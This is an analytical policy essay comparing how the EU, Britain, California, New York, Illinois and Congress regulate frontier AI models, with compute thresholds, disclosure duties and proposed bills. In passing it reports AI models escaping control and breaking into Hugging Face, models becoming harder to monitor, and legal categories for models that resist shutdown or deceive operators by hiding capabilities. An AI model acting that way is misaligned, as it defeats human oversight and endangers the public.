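The AI Act may not cover these incidents at all (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, so a dangerous unreleased model can exceed the compute threshold and still fall outside much of the law. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubted that the law reaches that far.

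Others thought the Commission was too timid. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). An open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, asked EU leaders to use the full range of penalties if necessary. The groups also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about their compute use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Without that ability, the Commission relies on developers to report truthfully when they cross the threshold.

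In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc wrote that Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

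## The British case for growth first and legislation later

Unlike the EU, which kept its duties for developers of the largest models, Britain never imposed any. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules, postponed them in 2025, and by early December 2026 had not published a bill or set a date for one. Ministers did not deny the risks, but argued that Britain, which depends on foreign models, could lose investment and access to the best AI if it legislated before other countries.

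### The bill planned in 2024

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, when the monarch read out the newly elected Labour government's planned laws, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Jones (2026) recalls in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

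In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, a member of the House of Lords described the short bill ministers had in mind. It would have applied only to the most advanced language models, made companies' existing voluntary agreements with the government legally binding, and turned the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing team, into a separate public body. According to Tech Monitor, companies would have had to submit their models to the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, for testing.

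The government never published the bill, so its trigger is unknown. It may have been a compute threshold like the EU's, but it could equally have been a test of what a model can do, or a list of companies that had already signed agreements. The planned duty is clearer. The bill would have let government scientists test the models themselves, whereas Biden's order made companies report the results of their own tests.

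### Three reasons for waiting

By mid-2025 the government had put the bill off for at least a year. Tech Monitor, citing the Guardian, reported that ministers did so because they wanted British rules to match American ones and did not want to discourage AI companies from expanding in Britain. They had also decided to write a longer bill that would deal with copyright.

Britain had reason to align its policy with the United States. When Labour promised legislation, Biden's reporting order was in force, and a British testing law would have fitted with it. A year later, Trump had revoked the order, Vance had warned in Paris against excessive regulation, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. A law on the most powerful models would have applied mostly to American companies. Because the United States had no frontier law for Britain to match, alignment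 in practice meant not passing one.

The second motive was economic growth. Prime Minister Keir Starmer repeatedly said that growth would depend partly on AI, as Ball (2026) notes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. In January 2025 his government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. They included more public computing power and zones where data centres would get planning permission faster.

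A company that can build its next data centre in any of several countries might avoid one with strict rules. How much this counts against the 2024 bill depends on what the duty applied to. A duty on training models in Britain would give companies a reason to train elsewhere, but they would face a duty on selling models in Britain wherever they put their data centres.

At a hearing on AI and human rights, a parliamentarian told the government that people were criticising the plan for putting innovation ahead of effective regulation, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The public also seemed to want more regulation. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cited by Tech Monitor, 88 percent thought the government should be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks.

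Copyright had little to do with frontier safety. The government had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush supported campaigns against the proposal, and the House of Lords fought the government over it during debates on a separate data bill. A government source told the Guardian that the AI bill could be used "to find a solution on copyright".

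This turned a bill about a handful of developers into one that had to settle a dispute between two industries. Copyright is the least convincing of the three reasons, since the government can test whether a model helps with biological weapons without first settling that dispute. Ministers may have feared that the Lords would add copyright clauses to a short bill anyway, but they could have published one to find out.

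### Regulation at the point of use

By 2026 ministers had a more general argument against a frontier law. In April a member of Parliament asked whether the government should require independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under this approach, a medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals and a financial regulator oversees AI in banks. Narayan said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions.

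Google and a16z had made much the same case in Washington. The case makes sense for most AI, but the 2024 promise concerned the few models outside that majority. A medical or financial regulator is poorly placed to judge whether a general-purpose model could help someone attack a power station.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. Jones found digital policy spread across other bills, on subjects such as cybersecurity, health data and facial recognition. Three weeks later, in a short debate, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked the government for its assessment of the case for an AI law covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

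### Pressure after the July incidents

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan, now AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee raised the July escape of OpenAI's models in a letter to Narayan, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for comprehensive legislation with duties proportionate to each system's risks. In its November reply, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

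Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, wanted to go much further and introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

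Narayan said that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that the country also lacked the power and data centres to build superintelligence. He therefore refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owner, and a developer that buys licences may train whatever it likes. A bigger problem with the argument is that even a complete ban on training in Britain would not affect models that companies train in California or Hangzhou and sell to British customers. The AI minister was also using copyright as a reason not to write a bill, although the government had first used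 it as a reason to write a longer one.

### The amendment to the cyber bill

On 12 October Narayan changed his emphasis. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the AI Security Institute to the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833, after earlier laws to protect child workers had failed because nobody could enforce them. The comparison also helps his critics, because the institute, unlike the inspectorate, has no laws to enforce.

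Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, looked to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, instead of a new AI bill. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to use the bill against AI risks, including loss of control. He was interested in "near misses", in which a system does something dangerous but causes no harm.

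The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Its stated purpose was to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. After consulting the industry, ministers would set the details through secondary legislation (rules they make under powers that an Act gives them).

In a hostile opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the amendment went much further than its stated purpose. By Smith's account, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. Smith also objected that the government had introduced these powers at the last substantive stage of the bill, which probably left Parliament one day to examine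 them.

The two descriptions are compatible, because a government can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. The objection about scrutiny is still fair. If Smith is right about the powers, the government was proposing something close to the testing law it had postponed in 2025, and leaving the important decisions to ministers.

The amendment does not appear to use a compute threshold. Smith explains that a developer could come under it if an energy company or data centre relied on its model, which would make the developer a critical supplier. The developer of a small open-weight model that helps to run an electricity network could therefore face duties, while the developer of a model trained with 10^26 operations could face none if no essential service used it. Few frontier developers are likely to avoid the duties this way, since they sell their models to almost every industry. But the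 duties would start only once a model was in use, which is late for a danger that exists as soon as the model is released.

The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 30 November, the government was still promising to pass it.

### Ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had meanwhile opened its own inquiry. The inquiry began on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained why they had left over safety. The committee then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, said Parliament could not let AI companies "unleash dangers they cannot control".

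On 18 November the committee published its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

1. No definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No legal power to get access to models.
3. No independent check on companies' claims about safety.
4. Too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models.
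5. No requirement to show evidence of safety before release.
6. No compulsory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or stop a model's deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for releases that a developer cannot reverse, such as open weights.
9. Inadequate liability and compensation for harm.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee thought Britain might need a combination of remedies, including targeted laws, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also suggested a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty could be stricter than the EU's Code of Practice, which lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

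The committee's summary proposes no compute threshold. The first gap it identifies concerns risk thresholds, which are based on how much danger society will tolerate rather than how much compute a developer has used. A law that followed the committee's advice would still need a way to decide which developers must hand over evidence, and it could use compute for this, as the EU does.

The committee also disputed the government's view of growth. It cited OECD estimates that AI could raise Britain's annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. It argued that businesses and the public will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. This is plausible, but the OECD estimated the benefits of AI, not how much of them Britain would gain by regulating or lose by waiting.

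The committee made a stronger case about the limits of voluntary testing. The institute relies on companies' cooperation, so it has no guarantee that they will provide a model before release or act when government scientists disagree with them. Narayan's October statement partly supports both sides. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so access without a law was working. But he also told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the American government to "retain access" to models before release.

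### International agreement first

On 30 November Burnham told Parliament's Liaison Committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little human involvement. He wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which holds its summit that November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would commit them to keeping AI under human control, making developers open about risks and incidents, letting independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and directing AI towards good uses. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, asked about an AI bill, said common international principles should come before more national legislation.

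At the Doha Forum on 5 December, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. She compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She put annual global spending on AI at more than £2 trillion and the AI Security Institute's funding at £80 million, a ratio of 25,000 to one.

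The next day Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that Britain could do little to restrain an industry concentrated in the United States and China, and that acting alone might deprive it of the technology it needs to defend itself, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Smith cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier law, so its 7 percent must have had other causes, such as other regulation or commercial decisions. The EU's figure was only four points higher despite the AI Act, which suggests that a frontier law might delay a few releases but would be unlikely to cut Britain off from new models.

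Britain is a smaller market than the EU, however, and companies could more easily do without it. Reynolds therefore has a reasonable case against a law that would make every developer wait for British approval, but a weaker one against a law that would only guarantee the institute the access it already gets.

Putting international agreement first also makes Britain dependent on other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham's plan needs both the United States and China on board. That may be difficult, since the United States would not even sign the Paris declaration. Burnham accepted that AI might advance so quickly that governments would have to introduce some safeguards before the summit.

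## The case for keeping the trigger and asking mainly for disclosure

California had more to lose from a frontier law than Britain did, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom still signed one, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he had vetoed the much stricter SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute trigger of 10^26 operations, but uses it mainly to make developers disclose how they manage severe risks.

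Supporters of this approach think the government should find out what the largest developers are doing before telling them what to do, and should keep the reporting burden light enough not to slow them down. Anthropic, which had asked the federal government for transparency standards, held part of this view.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers, before they began training a model, to protect it from theft, write a safety plan, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy under their control. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred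 them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, even those that trained no models themselves, to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model and to be able to cut them off. Developers of open-weight models had a particular reason to worry, because the release ban extended to modified copies. Before publishing a model's parameters, they would have had to judge what others might do by retraining it.

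According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size rather than how people use them. He argued that it would miss small models used in risky settings and over-regulate large ones used in harmless settings.

The same objection is weaker against SB 53, which uses the same number, because crossing the threshold brings much lighter obligations. The developer of a harmless model above 10^26 operations has to publish some documents that nobody needed. Under SB 1047, it would also have had to pay an auditor and risk a lawsuit over whether the release was reasonable. SB 53 may cover slightly more models, because legislators dropped SB 1047's second condition, that training cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's low estimate of $70 million per 10^26 operations, a model would have escaped SB 1047 until it reached about 1.4 × 10^26.

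Between the two bills, an expert group called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models finished a report in June 2025. The report strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report's findings the next month. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the final law adopted key elements of the report.

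Legislators gave their reasons in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported enough to protect the public. A legal duty would make every large developer do what the best ones already did. Legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although they warned that those companies' models might one day need legislation too.

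Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal framework in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislators had already passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. The table compares the two California bills with the RAISE Act as first passed and as amended in 2026.

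| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some smaller models trained from them | Above 10^26 operations |
| Size of developer | No test | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | More than $100 million spent on training compute | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
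| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Must cover ten topics | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must cover the same ten topics "in detail" |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | Banned | No ban |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
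| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if the violation did harm or posed an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 concerns the safety plan. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough. SB 53 requires the plan to cover topics such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased parameters and uses outside testers, but it lets the developer choose what to promise on each.

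SB 53 does a little more than require disclosure. It makes a large developer's voluntary commitments binding, because the state can fine the developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer can still weaken those commitments later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Two developers above the trigger

Suppose two independent companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One had $50 million in revenue last year and the other had $5 billion. SB 53 treats both as frontier developers, but only the second as a "large" one.

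| Duty under SB 53 | $50 million in revenue | $5 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Yes, with basic facts such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes, adding summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
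| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Avoid misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and about following its framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff, who must be told their rights | The same, plus an anonymous reporting channel |
| Civil fine | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

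Under SB 53, a smaller company has to do little more than describe its product, be honest about catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. If it fails to report one, the law sets no civil fine, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers. An employee it punished for reporting a danger could still sue.

Yet this company is hardly small in the ordinary sense. At Heim and Koessler's rate, its training run cost about $140 million, nearly three times its annual revenue, so it must have wealthy investors. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have given both companies the same duties, because neither bill considered revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives a possible real case, Safe Superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be doing large training runs without earning revenue.

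Revenue thresholds, which a16z had recommended, protect start-ups, but a model is no less dangerous because its developer has few sales. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so if the smaller company's revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, its heavier duties would begin only in 2028. A subsidiary of a large company cannot avoid those duties by having low revenue of its own, because the law also counts the revenue of companies that control it or that it controls.

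A $1 million fine is 0.02 percent of the larger company's annual revenue, or less than two hours' worth. The EU could fine the same company up to 3 percent of its turnover, or $150 million. A public lawsuit may worry the company more than California's fine.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but outsiders can see little of how it works in practice. Incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents every year in aggregated, anonymized form. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, through a civil action.

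### How New York gave up its release limit

New York's original bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), centred on two substantive duties for large developers. They had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a frontier model, and they could not deploy it if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing crimes without meaningful human involvement.

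AI companies urged Hochul to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She opened negotiations with a text that nearly copied that law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). On 19 December 2025 she signed the original bill after legislators agreed to replace most of it in the new year. She complained in a memorandum that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

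Hochul's objection was reasonable, because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk and a developer would have had to guess before release what a court might decide after a disaster. But she could have asked for a clearer definition. Instead, in March 2026 she signed an amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that has no release limit and no separate duty to put safeguards in place.

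The amendments also removed several less prominent provisions. Developers no longer have to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and the attorney general can no longer ask a court to order a developer to stop violating the law. Another deleted clause covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Under that clause, a developer that had spent $100 million on frontier models would have owed the same duties for any distilled model that cost more than $5 million to train. Now a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the law, however capable it is.

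Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists an annual audit and whistleblower protection among the losses, but the bill that passed in June had neither. Legislators had removed the audit in an earlier amendment, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes.

Replacing the compute-cost test with a revenue test is awkward for people worried about China because it may give a Chinese developer lighter duties than an American rival with a similar model, unless the Chinese developer belongs to a large corporate group. City & State reported that the original test would have covered AI companies in countries such as China, where they generally have lower revenue.

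The bill's sponsors did win some provisions that SB 53 lacks. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, starting when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Large developers must file a statement identifying their main owners and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

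### Is disclosure too weak to prevent harm?

A developer can comply fully with SB 53 and still release a dangerous model, as long as it has written honestly that it will accept a high risk. A developer that promises never to release a model with certain abilities can be fined if it releases one. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, which is the opposite of what the law's supporters want. The original RAISE Act avoided this problem by setting a minimum standard that applied whatever the developer had promised.

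SB 53's incident reporting is also weaker than it sounds. The theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt by an incident like this, California could require a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. New York's original definition of a reportable incident was broader and included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended RAISE Act uses California's narrower definition.

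Supporters of disclosure can reply that publication changes behaviour even without a safety standard. Once a framework is public, rivals, journalists and customers can compare it with others, and a company that weakens it has to explain why. Employees who know that a published claim is false can report it with legal protection. The argument is plausible for companies that care about their reputation, but those companies are also the most likely to have been careful already.

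SB 53 goes further in one important respect than the EU's AI Act, which generally exempts research and testing before release. The California law requires large developers to explain how they manage risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of those risks. If the most dangerous models are ones that companies have not released, these could be the law's most useful provisions.

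The value of disclosure depends largely on what officials do with it. If a summary shows a serious danger, SB 53 does not let California stop the developer, so the state would have to pass another law, use an existing one or persuade the company. That might be acceptable if dangers appear gradually, but it would be little help if the first clear warning were a catastrophe.

### Is disclosure the first step to more?

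Opponents of regulation fear that a light law makes a heavier one easier to pass, and some supporters openly hope it does. After New York's deal, Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, told City & State that the negotiators had shown SB 53 to be "merely a first step", not the limit that some in the industry had claimed it was.

Illinois provides the best test so far. On 6 July 2026, nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same 10^26 trigger and $500 million revenue test as California's law, and nearly the same framework. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant further step.

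The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its payment cannot depend on the result. It gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

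The opponents were right that more requirements would follow. But the auditor checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework and met its disclosure duties, and cannot reject the framework as too weak or block a release, so the audit makes the developer's promises more credible but no stricter. The audit in SB 1047 would have been more demanding, starting two years earlier and checking compliance with a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

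It is also unclear whether SB 53 led to the Illinois audit. Legislators had proposed audits in SB 1047 and in the first version of the RAISE Act before SB 53 became law. A draft of SB 53 also included an audit, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Illinois legislators revived an idea that California had dropped, and they could have done so even if SB 53 had not passed.

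In New York, SB 53 had the opposite effect. The companies and Hochul used it as an alternative to a stricter bill, which then lost its release limit. A light law can therefore weaken later legislation as well as strengthen it, depending on whether legislators start from something stronger or weaker. The laws of California, New York and Illinois now do not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

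Opponents still have reason to expect further requirements. The Daily Herald reported that Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, compared the bill to the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel. Cars and aircraft must now meet safety standards before anyone can sell them, so the comparison will not reassure a company that fears licensing. New York's new office can also consider more reporting and publication requirements without going back to the legislature.

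The companies that would pay for the audits seem less worried. The news aggregator Particle News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and harm to open-source work. Only a year earlier, OpenAI had asked for federal protection from state rules. Large developers may find an audit of their own promises easier to accept than someone else's standard. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so companies also have a strong interest in keeping the three laws similar.

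All three states let a developer meet some of their requirements by following an equivalent federal rule, if one exists and the state accepts it. Illinois made its audit harder to avoid by accepting only a federal rule that also requires independent audits. Congress could still override all three laws.

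## The case that national strength needs binding federal duties

Some members of Congress accept that the United States is competing with China over AI but, unlike Vance and Sacks, conclude that the government should have more control over the largest models because they matter so much to national power. Between December 2024 and July 2026, members of both parties wrote four proposals with a trigger of 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's revoked order. Congress has passed none of them.

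### How a country could lose its lead

A country that leads in AI research can lose its advantage without being overtaken. Thieves who copy a model's parameters get in an afternoon what took its developer months of work and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Saboteurs could alter the parameters or the training data so that the model fails when the army or a power company relies on it. A developer could also lose control of a model that then attacks American computers.

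Companies have good reasons to prevent all of this, but they would bear only part of the harm if they failed. A developer that loses its parameters to a rival loses some sales, while the country might lose a military advantage. The developer will therefore tend to spend less on security than the country would want. The government can't easily make up the difference, because it can't help protect a model it doesn't know exists.

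Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan (Democrats), and Angus King (independent) made this case in December 2024. They wanted a federal office to defend frontier models against misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. In their bill's findings, they cited warnings from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as well as testimony that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to extreme risks from these models.

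Events in 2026 made the argument more concrete. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional abilities in cyberattack and defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate afterwards, especially among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

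These events are good evidence that frontier models are a security matter. They are weaker evidence that the government needs binding duties to learn about such events, since Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI disclosed the break-in without a federal law requiring them to. Supporters of binding duties can reply that the next company might keep quiet, and that a public announcement may come too late to be useful.

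### The Romney bill

The U.S. Senate bill *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* covered models above 10^26 operations that were general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology or hacking. A model also had to be accessible to users in the United States, so a Chinese model offered to Americans would have counted.

A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The test would have compared what a person could do with the model against what the same person could do without any frontier model. A developer would have run the test itself and sent in the results before release. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and banned the release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to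 prison for up to ten years.

This was milder than the licence four of the senators had proposed earlier, because the office would not have had to review every model. To prevent theft, the government's cybersecurity agency would have worked with the National Security Agency to set binding standards for how developers protect model parameters. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check who their foreign customers were.

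The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no realistic chance of passing. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw it as a bipartisan "launchpad" for the next Congress, according to the group's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*. But in January 2025, Romney retired and Trump revoked Biden's order.

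### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the next bill on 29 September 2025. By then the administration had abandoned both the reporting order and the export control on model parameters. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines an "advanced" system as any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

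The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and every developer of an advanced system would have to take part. Developers would also have to give the department whatever it needed for the programme, which could include a model's code, training data and parameters. These duties would begin when a company took steps to start a training run, so they could apply long before a model's release.

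The department would look for several kinds of danger:

- loss of control, which includes a model that resists being shut down
- use of the model as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group
- threats to critical infrastructure
- "scheming", meaning that a model deceives the people who run it, for instance by hiding what it can do
- significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labour market

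Officials could test for most of these in a laboratory, but not for damage to the labour market, which depends on how millions of people use a model.

A developer that did not take part could not release its model, even as open weights. The fine for refusing to take part, or for releasing a model anyway, would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, or 7.3 percent of revenue. Under California's SB 53, the same company faces at most $1 million per violation.

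Despite these penalties, the bill contains no safety standard. A developer that cooperated with testing could still release a model that did badly in every test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before release. But the bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not specify whether the department must finish them before release. A company might therefore hand over its files and release the model the next day, or a slow department might delay the release for months by treating the testing as unfinished.

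The programme's main purpose was to prepare for later legislation. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

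Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provided no new money. It called the programme a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become active regulation. The worry is reasonable, since the senators were asking officials to design a licensing system. But "certain" is too strong, because Congress would have to pass another law before anyone needed a licence.

A bigger problem for a bill with a security purpose is that it could increase the risk of theft. It sets no security standards for developers, but it would let the government collect the parameters of the country's best models. The Energy Department manages nuclear weapons and has experience keeping secrets, but each extra copy gives spies another target. Officials could reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' own computers, though the bill would not require them to.

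The bill went to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would give developers relief from state laws and impose federal duties in their place. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them.

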